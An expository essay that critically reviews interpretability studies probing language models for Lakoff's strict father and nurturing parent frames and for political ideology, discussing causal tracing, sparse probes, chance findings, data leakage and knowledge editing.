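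Finding one small component with a strong and specific effect on the frame would refute this hypothesis, but a failed search would do little to confirm it, because the researchers may have used the wrong tool. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a linear probe would miss a concept that the network represents in a strongly curved form, and a search through single coordinates would miss one that it represents as a direction.

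A successful probe doesn't refute it either, because the probe could label texts correctly by adding up traces of a thousand small regularities that the network itself never combines. A more demanding test could draw on Lakoff's theory that one model of the family lies behind opinions on both child-rearing and taxes. Researchers could find a direction using only stories about parents, add it to the network's activations while it answers questions about welfare and prisons, and see whether the answers become more conservative. If the network has only separate regularities about fathers and about governments, the answers should stay about the same.

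## Were the strict father and nurturing parent frames found inside Llama-3?

Asghari and Nenno ran four experiments. In the first two, they tested whether language models can write and recognise texts that evoke particular frames. In the last two, they searched Llama-3-8B for the strict father and nurturing parent frames. For each frame, they found a single coordinate that separates texts with the frame from other texts about 80 percent of the time. Each coordinate probably carries some information about the texts, but that could be only that they are about parents.

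### Can the models write and recognise the frames?

The first experiment covered ten frames in five opposed pairs: the two family frames; "us vs. them" and mutual support; two frames about nature; two about how information spreads; and two about illusion and truth, one of them based on Plato's allegory of the cave. Five models wrote the texts: OpenAI's GPT-4 and four much smaller models that anyone can download. Given the name of a frame, a model had to write one paragraph evoking it, as an original story, a passage from the Bible or a summary of a science fiction novel or film. This gave 27 texts for each frame.

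Two annotators judged whether each text was coherent, whether it evoked the intended frame and whether quoted material was faithful to its source. They agreed 88 percent of the time, and a third annotator settled the disagreements. If the 88 percent refers to the judgement about frames, and each annotator accepted about 70 percent of the texts, as the final results suggest, then two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 58 percent. The annotators' agreement would then be roughly 70 percent of the way from chance to perfect, which is respectable for such an abstract judgement. Knowing which frame each text was supposed to evoke gave them some help.

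The table gives the number of texts that the annotators accepted.

| Model | Original stories | Bible passages | Science fiction | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 72% |
| Yi-6B | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 65% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 55% |

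Annotators recognized the nurturing parent in 24 of its 27 texts and the strict father in 19. Many of the failures were borderline cases. The annotators thought, for example, that a dictator resembles a strict father but isn't one. About a third of the accepted Bible and science fiction texts contained invented details, so a model could evoke the right frame while getting its source wrong.

The frame "information follows individual dispositions" scored lowest, at 10 of 27. Asghari and Nenno say in retrospect that they should have called it "confirmation bias". If a more familiar name would have raised the score, the models' success depends partly on what they have learned about the names of frames, which matters when searching for frames inside the network.

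In the second experiment, Asghari and Nenno asked models to recognise frames in finished texts. They first asked an open question about which frames a text evoked, but a text can evoke several. For example, a father who checks his child's homework fits both family frames. They then asked the models to rate, as a percentage, how far each text evoked the "strict father" frame and how far it evoked the "nurturing parent" frame. They used only texts that the annotators had accepted, left out Vicuna's texts, and rewrote any that revealed the answer with words such as *strict* or *nurturing*. The table shows how often each model answered 80 percent or more.

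| Texts | Llama-3-70B: strict / nurturing | Llama-3-8B: strict / nurturing | Llama-2-7B: strict / nurturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strict father texts | 16 / 5 | 14 / 13 | 11 / 13 |
| 20 nurturing parent texts | 3 / 20 | 2 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| 120 texts with other frames | 17 / 18 | 10 / 3 | 38 / 74 |

Llama-3-70B, the largest of the three, recognised every text that had one of the two frames. Llama-2-7B did badly: it identified the nurturing parent frame in most of the texts about other frames, and its percentages hardly correlated with those of Llama-3-70B (0.19). Yet Llama-2-7B wrote the convincing story about Mr. Johnson and his daughter, so a model can produce a frame on request without being able to recognise it reliably, at least when asked in this way.

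Llama-3-8B, the model that Asghari and Nenno went on to search, did well on the strict father question, giving high scores to 14 of the 16 strict father texts and only 2 of the 20 nurturing parent texts. But it gave high nurturing parent scores to 13 of the 16 strict father texts, as well as to 17 of the 20 nurturing parent texts and only 3 of the 120 others. These scores track whether a text is about parents much more closely than what kind of parents it describes. Some texts do evoke both frames, but Llama-3-70B gave high nurturing parent scores to only 5 of the 16 strict father texts. A search for the nurturing parent inside Llama-3-8B might well find a representation of parents in general.

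### Tracing the name of the frame

Asghari and Nenno took their hypothesis about where a frame would appear in the model from research on facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues had found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, builds up information about a subject such as the Space Needle at the last token of its name. Attention heads in later layers then copy it to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Asghari and Nenno expected frames to work the same way, with information about the strict father appearing first at the last token of "strict father", in the early layers, and then at the last token of the prompt, in the middle layers.

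Asghari and Nenno tested this with causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used for facts. They gave Llama-3-8B the prompt "In the 'strict father' frame, misbehavior is met with", which it continues with "punishment". When the prompt names the nurturing parent instead, it continues with "empathy". They saved the activations from a normal run, then replaced the numbers that represent "strict father" with random noise, which made the model produce nonsense. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved activation each time, and recorded the probability of "punishment".

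For the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the effect of putting it back is

$$\text{effect}(\ell,t) = P(\text{punishment} \mid \text{noise},\, h_{\ell,t}\text{ restored}) - P(\text{punishment} \mid \text{noise}).$$

For both frames, the right word was restored, as expected, at the last token of the frame's name in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later ones. Asghari and Nenno chose layer 17 for their next experiment because it is one of the first layers with a strong effect at the end of the prompt.

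The effect at the end of the prompt is little evidence of frames, because every prompt would show it. A transformer computes its next word from the last token's activation after the last layer, so restoring that activation must restore the original answer exactly, whatever the prompt is about. Meng and colleagues called strong effects there "unsurprising" for this reason. Their discovery was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject. Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at that token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The useful information from the later site in Llama-3-8B is that its effect begins at about layer 17, so whatever the model needs to answer "punishment" has reached the end of the prompt by then.

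The early site is harder to dismiss, but it shows where the model processes the frame's name. In ordinary English, strict fathers punish, so a model that had never encountered Lakoff's theory could complete the sentence from the meaning of *strict*. A story can convey the frame without naming it, as when a reader infers it from how Mr. Johnson behaves. Asghari and Nenno had stories without the giveaway words but did not trace those, so their result is closer to how the model processes the meaning of "strict father" than to how it recognizes the frame in a text.

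Using noise also makes the result less specific. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a trace can find only what differs between the normal run and the corrupted one. Noise removes everything the name contributes, including the fact that the sentence concerns a family. They recommend swapping in a related prompt instead. For the frames, that would mean copying activations from the strict father prompt into a run on the nurturing parent prompt and finding where the output changes from "empathy" to "punishment". Both prompts mention a parent and misbehaviour, so the trace would pick out what distinguishes the two frames. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data, which could make the results unreliable. It accepts noise when the two prompts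 don't line up token by token, which may be a problem with names of different lengths.

Restoring an activation also shows only that it is enough to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head carries "Nobel" to the next token, and one later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output, so the trace would miss the head. To find the head, researchers have to put corrupted activations into a normal run instead and see which ones break the answer.

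The choice of layer 17 rests on a single sentence for each frame. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through GPT-2 XL, using several wordings. The trace peaked at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 with a third wording. The peaks fell in a similar region, and Benz and colleagues regard these cases as a reason for further study. A single-sentence trace is probably still accurate enough for choosing a layer to probe, since the residual stream carries information forward and the layers around 17 are likely to contain much the same information.

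### One coordinate out of 4,096

For the fourth experiment, Asghari and Nenno recorded the activation at the last token in layer 17 for texts with and without each frame. They kept only texts on which human and machine judgements agreed, and control texts that evoked neither frame. This left too few examples, so they had GPT-4 write about 20 more stories for each frame, which brought the groups to about 39 texts each. One probe distinguished strict father texts from controls, and another distinguished nurturing parent texts from controls. With 20 percent of the texts held out for testing, each probe had about 31 training texts and 8 test texts per group.

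A probe with 4,096 weights could easily memorise 62 training texts, so Asghari and Nenno restricted it using recursive feature elimination. This method fits a probe to all the coordinates, discards those with the least influence, and repeats until a chosen number remain. They tried keeping five coordinates and keeping only one.

They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the texts labelled "strict father" that really are, with recall $R$, the share of the strict father texts that the probe finds:

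$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Result | Strict father | Nurturing parent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with five coordinates, training texts | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| F1 with five coordinates, held-out texts | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| F1 with one coordinate, training texts | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| F1 with one coordinate, held-out texts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Position of the one coordinate | 133 | 529 |

Asghari and Nenno find it fascinating that one coordinate out of 4,096 can separate the texts this well. A single coordinate would be a strange place for a frame, since the axes of the residual stream have no special status. For that reason, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who developed this kind of sparse probe in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied it to the neurons of the feed-forward layers. A more basic difficulty is that a search through 4,096 coordinates will always find one that separates the texts to some degree.

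Suppose that all 4,096 coordinates contained pure noise, independent of each other and of the texts. For any one coordinate, a researcher can choose a cut-off and guess "strict father" for every text on one side of it. Let $d$ be the largest gap that any cut-off produces between the two groups. If 70 percent of the controls and 20 percent of the strict father texts lie below the cut-off, then $d$ is 0.5, and the rule is right about 70 percent of the controls and 80 percent of the strict father texts, or 75 percent overall. In general, for groups of equal size,

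$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

With 31 texts in each group, the probability that a noise coordinate reaches a gap of at least $d$ is approximately $2e^{-31d^2}$. Among 4,096 coordinates, about one should reach the gap for which this probability is 1 in 4,096:

$$2e^{-31d^2} = \frac{1}{4096} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^2 = \frac{\ln 8192}{31} \approx 0.29 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 0.54.$$

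If the 4,096 coordinates were independent noise, the best one would still sort about 77 percent of the training texts correctly, or 48 of 62. The reported training F1 scores were 0.78 and 0.80. F1 differs from accuracy, but the two are usually close when the groups are equally large. Real coordinates are also correlated, so there are fewer independent chances for a high score. But even if they amounted to only 400 independent coordinates, the best would reach 73 percent on noise. So the training scores for one coordinate are almost no evidence that it carries information about the frame.

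The held-out texts are much better evidence, because a coordinate that won by luck should drop back to 50 percent on new texts. The strict father score of 0.81 fits 13 right out of 16, if Asghari and Nenno averaged F1 over the two groups, and the nurturing parent's 0.88 fits 14 out of 16. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right with a probability of

$$\frac{560+120+16+1}{65{,}536} \approx 1.1\%,$$

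and 14 or more with a probability of about 0.2 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. With so few texts the score is still imprecise. A coordinate that gets 13 of 16 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere between 54 and 96 percent.

This reasoning assumes that Asghari and Nenno set the test texts aside before they searched for the coordinate, but they do not say whether they did. If the search used all 78 texts, the same calculation with 39 in each group gives an accuracy of about 74 percent from noise alone. Accuracy on the test texts would be similar, because they too were used to choose the coordinate. That would be about 12 right out of 16, one fewer than the strict father probe got.

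Mistakes of this kind are common and can have large effects. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* reports a deliberate test of this one in models that predict people's traits from brain scans. When the test data were included in choosing which brain measurements to use, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems rose from 0.01, chance level, to 0.48. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found that various leaks between training and test data had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. There is no sign that Asghari and Nenno's study has this problem, and they published their code and texts, so someone could check.

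### Does the coordinate track the frame or the topic?

If the held-out scores are sound, coordinates 133 and 529 carry information about some difference between the groups of texts, but the groups differ in more than their frames. The controls came from the other eight frames, which concern topics such as nature, society and the spread of information. The word *father* appears in all the strict father texts, and *discipline*, *children* and *son* are among the next most frequent words. The most frequent words in the nurturing parent texts are *children*, *parent* and *child*, followed by *love* and *care*. A rule that looked only for the word *father* would find every strict father text and would make mistakes only on control texts that also contained the word.

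Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the same problem with politicians. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may detect people in general. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from other people's names may detect anything political, such as the words "Democratic Party". The examples without the concept determine what a probe can learn to ignore, and nothing in Asghari and Nenno's experiment prevented the probe from relying on parenthood.

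A coordinate that responds to GPT-4's writing style would also have separated the groups to some extent. GPT-4 wrote at least half of the texts with each family frame, because of the stories added at the end. It wrote at most 24 of the 120 possible controls, because it had written only three texts per frame in the first experiment.

Asghari and Nenno recognise part of the problem. They call their study exploratory and write that, with so few texts, the probe may be using shortcuts, such as detecting authority or punishment in the strict father texts and care in the nurturing parent texts. But they argue that each word affects many coordinates, so one coordinate standing out suggests that the elements of a frame reinforce each other. Fatherhood, discipline and authority might each shift coordinate 133 slightly in the same direction, producing a noticeable shift together.

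That may well be what happens, but it would happen without a frame too. Stories about sailing contain boats, wind and harbours, and those words could also add up along some coordinate and make sailing stories easy to pick out. The reply's explanation of how one coordinate could separate two groups of texts applies to any theme with its own vocabulary. An easy check would be to repeat the search with sailing stories in place of the strict father texts. If a single coordinate again reached 80 percent, the original result would be much less interesting.

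Comparing the two frames with each other would be more telling, since both sets of texts are about parents, but Asghari and Nenno compared each frame only with the controls. The two searches ended on different coordinates, which is weak evidence that the network separates the frames. With 31 training texts per group, many coordinates would have nearly equal scores and chance would decide which came first, so even two searches that detected only parenthood could have ended on different ones. Llama-3-8B's answers in the second experiment are better evidence that it distinguishes strict fathers from nurturing parents. It rated 14 of 16 strict father texts as highly strict and only 2 of 20 nurturing ones. A direct comparison would probably find some difference in its activations. A further test would be needed to show that this difference reflects the model of authority that Lakoff described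 and not just sternness in parents. A probe trained on family stories would have to work on political texts that mention no family.

### Would knowing the location help someone change the frame?

Asghari and Nenno did not alter either coordinate to see what the model would write. They suggest this as a next step and say it might make it possible to remove undesirable frames from a discourse. The idea seems natural, because Meng and colleagues had gone from tracing facts to editing them. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, chosen with the help of causal tracing, so that the model associates, say, the Space Needle with Paris.

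A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that locating facts had contributed little to editing them. They separately traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and many seemed to sit outside the layers that people usually edit. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at several layers. If a trace shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the trace for that fact is strong.

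At most layers, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was close to zero, and at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the strength of the trace raised this to only 94.8 percent.

ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so the traces had little variation to explain within a layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, whose success varied more, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Traces never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation. They came closest to being useful in an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up by adding noise to the input.

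Tracing shows where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, but editing depends on where changing the weights will have the desired effect on the output. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues did not conclude that the traces were wrong. They also point out that they studied only short English statements of fact, in two fairly small models.

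Later studies have mostly supported them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing every fact at one well-chosen layer works better than editing at the layers suggested by tracing. On a set of biographical facts, accuracy on the edited statements in GPT-2 XL was 0.83 with the fixed layer and 0.69 with the traced layers. In Google's Gemma3-12B, it was 0.85 and 0.68. The fixed layer had an advantage because Datta and colleagues picked it using the same test questions, but they report that layers picked on other data also worked well.

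In other types of models, stronger traces don't always mark better places to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the correlation between trace strength and edit success across layers was 0.98. In the other, Dream, it was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the traces had faded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better in places with stronger traces in models that take spoken input. So a trace may be a good guide in a particular model, but researchers have to test that each time.

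How a location is identified also seems to matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) worked with three models, including Llama-3-8B, and found that edits guided by methods like causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole network. Edits worked better when they targeted an intermediate step. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, on the theory that the model retrieves the sport there. Edits to those layers held up better when the question was rephrased as multiple choice, and were harder to undo by retraining. An equivalent search for the strict father would look for the layers where probes could first detect a father's strictness from the details of a story, well before the model has to produce a word like "punishment".

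Even a successful edit can be poor evidence that the researchers found the right place. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, a 2024 critique of this line of work, used ROME, a method meant for editing facts, to make GPT-2 XL write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". Edits to facts worked reliably for the exact wording but did much worse on tests with synonyms and reversed statements. The critique describes what the method changes as patterns of token expression that are sometimes brittle. The link from "strict father" to "punishment" could be such a pattern.

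Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed the problem more clearly using the concept of truthfulness. An earlier study had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a Llama-based model, and had made the model's answers more truthful by steering those heads. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the same simple method worked far worse on 16 randomly picked heads, which seemed to strongly support the claim that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. But when they searched for the best possible edit to each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of retraining across all the heads. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, 5 were each enough on their own, and none of those 5 had scored well on the probe.

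Anyone who takes up Asghari and Nenno's suggestion would therefore need the same comparison. If changing coordinate 133 made Mr. Johnson a gentler father, they would then need to put as much effort into changing other randomly chosen coordinates and see whether he softened just as much.

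## Is political ideology stored along a direction?

Researchers have studied political ideology inside language models more closely than any other social-science construct, using hundreds of politicians and as many as 190,491 texts, whereas Asghari and Nenno had about 78. Linear probes predict a politician's voting record, or the party of a tweet's author, with high accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than there is for a strict father coordinate. But party, personal reputation and ideology are closely correlated in American politics, so a probe trained to predict one of them may be detecting another.

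Most of this work builds on *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025), which trained probes to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of members of Congress.

### How votes become an ideology score

Poole and Rosenthal's method for turning roll-call votes into DW-NOMINATE scores assumes that each member has an "ideal point" on a scale, and that each bill offers a choice between two other points, one for the outcome if it passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Members usually vote for the outcome nearer to their ideal point, but not always. On a scale with one dimension, the probability that a member at position $x$ votes yes is

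$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\Big(\beta\big[e^{-w^2(x-y)^2/2} - e^{-w^2(x-n)^2/2}\big]\Big),$$

where $y$ and $n$ are the positions of the two outcomes, and $\beta$ and $w$ set how strongly distance affects votes. Suppose passing a bill leads to 0.4 and rejecting it leads to −0.2. A member at 0.5 will probably vote yes and a member at −0.5 will probably vote no, while a member at 0.1, halfway between the outcomes, could go either way. A program searches for the positions of all members and bills that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Members' positions may drift steadily over their careers, which puts different Congresses on a common scale.

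No one labels the bills as liberal or conservative before the program runs. Political scientists interpret the main dimension as running from liberal to conservative because people like Elizabeth Warren appear at one end and people like Rand Paul at the other. A second dimension captures other divisions, such as regional or racial ones, and the probing studies leave it out.

One dimension can fit the votes well even if members' opinions have several. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of political ratings on social media, cites an argument by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks that this happens under strong polarisation, because nearly every vote then follows the party split. A probe trained by regression on one number per politician can return only one direction, so its success can't show that a model represents ideology in just one dimension.

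### Probing with politicians' names

Kim and colleagues used 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), counting replacements, non-voting delegates and the President. They asked a model to generate a statement by each politician and started its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at the end of this prompt, before the model had written any of the statement.

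Llama-2-7B, one of their three models, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, and each head outputs 128 numbers. They fitted a separate probe to each head by ridge regression, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2 + \lambda \|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the head's output for politician $i$ and $y_i$ is the DW-NOMINATE score. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its training data. They trained the probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted scores put the politicians in the right order and about 0 if the order is random.

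The best head reached a correlation of 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral-7B and 0.861 in Vicuna-7B. Many heads in the middle layers (about layers 10 to 20) came close to 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.86 and 0.89.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether linear probes were enough by training small neural networks on the same outputs. The networks did about as well as the probes, reaching 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head reached only about 0.15, which is roughly what chance should produce. With 276 politicians in each half, chance typically shifts the averaged correlation by about 0.04, and the largest shift among 1,024 heads should be a little more than three times that. Picking the best of many options therefore hardly matters here, although it was a serious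 problem with 62 training texts.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the probes could fit any systematic label. They replaced each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$, which scrambles the order of the politicians without making it random. The best heads reached about 0.55, which the researchers describe as poor. This result is harder to interpret, because a probe that detected only party would still do fairly well on the new label. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets a new score of 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

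### How much of the correlation is party?

In recent Congresses, practically all Democrats have had lower DW-NOMINATE scores than practically all Republicans. A probe can therefore get a high correlation just by telling the parties apart. If the parties are of equal size and don't overlap, and the probe separates them perfectly, the overall rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\,r,$$

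where $r$ is the average rank correlation within each party. A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would have $r = 0$ and still score 0.75.

By this formula, Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 within each party, or more if the probe sometimes gets the party wrong. The average of the 32 best heads, at 0.870, corresponds to 0.48. So the probes seem to detect differences within each party, such as that between Joe Manchin and Ilhan Omar, but only moderately well. Reporting the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans would show how well.

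Texts give some evidence of a graded scale too. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy fall roughly in that order along the main direction in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A scale of ideology would produce this order, but so would a party detector that gave middling scores to texts it could not classify.

### Who someone is and what they are saying

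Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are widely available online. Without retraining the probes, they replaced the politicians with 400 news outlets and began the answer with "[outlet] reported that". The probes' predictions correlated at between 0.72 and 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that uses politically balanced panels of analysts to place outlets on a left-right scale. News outlets have no voting records, so the probes must be detecting something more general than a memorised score. But the prompt again contains little besides a name, and Fox News has a political reputation just as Rand Paul does, so the probes may be detecting reputation.

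In his Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested how well probes could predict ideology from a name alone. He gave three models the names of the same members of Congress and asked them to reverse the letters and output nothing else. He then trained new probes to predict the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each condition.

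| Names and task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, generate a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, reverse the letters of the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament 1999–2004, generate a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Even when a model is given a task that doesn't depend on politics, such as spelling a senator's name backwards, information correlated with her politics reaches the end of the prompt, where a probe can detect it. Llama-2's score of 0.77 is about what a probe would get from party alone. Some of this information may not be specific to the individual. For instance, most of the women in that Congress were Democrats, so a first name that suggests a woman is also a clue to party.

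The correlations are between 0.08 and 0.20 higher when the model has to produce a statement than when it does the spelling task. The difference could come from the stance the model is about to voice, or the spelling task could draw attention to the letters of the name, so that less information about the person reaches the end of the prompt. The control doesn't separate these explanations. It does show that the model needn't represent a stance to produce a high correlation in the original experiment, because each politician's name always came with that politician's usual views.

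Nourji concludes that the probes do not isolate an abstract representation of ideology independent of identity, and proposes further controls, such as using the names of people who are not politicians. A researcher could also separate name from stance by asking the model for a statement in which Elizabeth Warren argues against taxing wealth, or for a statement by an unnamed politician whose opinions the prompt describes. In the Warren test, the probe would be tracking stance if its score changed with the argument, and Warren's identity if the score stayed the same as for her usual statements.

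Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their probes detect more than famous names. They ran the probes word by word over essays the models wrote about policy issues, with no politician in the prompt. The scores were liberal on a passage saying that a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body, and conservative a few lines later where the same essay called abortion the intentional ending of a human life. These examples are hand-picked, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic test for later.

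### The European Parliament

Nourji mainly wanted to know whether language models also represent European ideology, and the letter-reversal task was a control. He used scores for 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries. Hix, Noury and Roland had derived these scores from the Parliament's votes with the same method used for the American scores.

The probes did worse on European members, as the bottom row of the table shows, and generalized less well to members they were not trained on. Probes for the American Congresses of the same years reached between 0.80 and 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the difference. More likely, the models saw far less English text about most European members than about American ones. The European left-right scale may also match the American one imperfectly. Nourji could not separate these two explanations.

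Nourji then compared which heads were the most predictive. Heads that predicted American ideology well usually did comparatively well for the European Parliament too, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 across all heads. The correlations between either set of results and the letter-reversal results were only 0.48 to 0.62. He takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology.

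The comparison has a weakness, because the American and European prompts are nearly identical and both end with "said that", while the letter-reversal prompt differs in both task and wording. The same heads may carry any fact about a named person to the end of a "said that" prompt. One could test this by keeping the prompt and training probes on something unpolitical, such as the politicians' ages. If the same heads ranked highest again, their ranking would have little to do with ideology. The ranking also doesn't show whether American and European ideology share a direction, since a head could represent them along different directions and still rank highly for both.

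Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether the direction is shared. In an appendix, they applied the American probes unchanged to 411 political parties around the world. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with the parties' left-right scores. The correlation was 0.92 for New Zealand, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for some other countries. Each country has only a few parties, so these national figures are rough, but they suggest that the American direction works best for countries whose politics the models learned about from English text.

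### Probing with tweets

A better way to avoid relying on politicians' names is to use what they write. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, took 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, ran each one separately through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained probes on the residual stream at every layer to predict whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC started at 0.53 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, which Tam chose for the later experiments, it was 0.945 on the full data and 0.935 in cross-validation. The parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages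 sorts about 83 percent of the tweets correctly.

When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam infers that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. That may be so, but the comparison is uneven because the probe learned from many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any.

The probe could also have learned to recognise authors. Congress had hundreds of members over this period, so the average member contributed a few hundred tweets. If tweets went into the five cross-validation groups at random, nearly every author would appear in both the training and the test data. As an example of a tweet with no partisan content, Tam mentions the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul tweets every December. A probe trained on a few of these would correctly label the next one Republican, but for reasons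 unrelated to ideology. Local place names, staff sign-offs and favourite hashtags could also help the probe recognise authors.

The standard precaution is to keep all of an author's tweets in the same group, so that every test uses people who were not in the probe's training data. Tam describes the procedure only as five-fold cross-validation and does not mention this precaution. Partisan language surely accounts for much of the 0.935, but measuring how much would require repeating the test with new authors. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem because each of their politicians appeared only once.

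The probe's scores are hard to interpret outside tweets. In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave the model 84 unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. Nearly all of them scored on the Republican side, and their average of 0.169 was more than twice the average of 0.080 for Republican politicians' tweets. Yet the model went on to give balanced answers to all the political sentences.

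Tam also ran the sentences through the base model, the version from before Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The base model's scores were about four times as spread out, and its text was often openly partisan. Given a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it continued as if the Foundation were writing. Tam concludes that the later training left the partisan direction in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

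A more mundane explanation is that the zero point doesn't carry over to new kinds of text. A probe fitted to tweets learns where the boundary between the parties lies for tweets, and short unfinished sentences may all fall on one side of it for reasons unrelated to politics. Kim and colleagues' probes had a similar offset. Their average scores on ordinary essays were slightly conservative in all three models, although raters found the models' statements on the same issues liberal. Such a probe may rank similar texts sensibly, but a score above zero in a new setting can't be read as Republican.

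### One direction or several?

Tam describes partisanship in the model as "a single geometric axis" that researchers can precisely locate. Some of Tam's own results are evidence against this description, although the result that looks most damaging is less damaging than it seems.

Besides training a probe, Tam tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activation for Republican tweets and the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC at layer 18 was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. But such a gap can appear when there is only one partisan signal. Imagine two coordinates,

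$$A = p + s, \qquad B = s,$$

where $p$ is 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, and $s$ is something unrelated, such as how formal the tweet is, which varies with a standard deviation of 2.5. The party averages differ only in $A$, so the difference of averages points along $A$. Its AUC is poor, because formality swamps party:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{2.5\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.71.$$

A trained probe can do much better by computing $A - B$, which cancels the formality and recovers party exactly. The gap in this example is as large as Tam's, even though party has a single dimension.

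The direction that best predicts party from a network's activations is not necessarily the right one to add when steering the network. In the example, party changes only $A$, but the probe's weights are 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$. Adding the probe's direction to an activation therefore also changes $B$ and whatever later layers compute from it.

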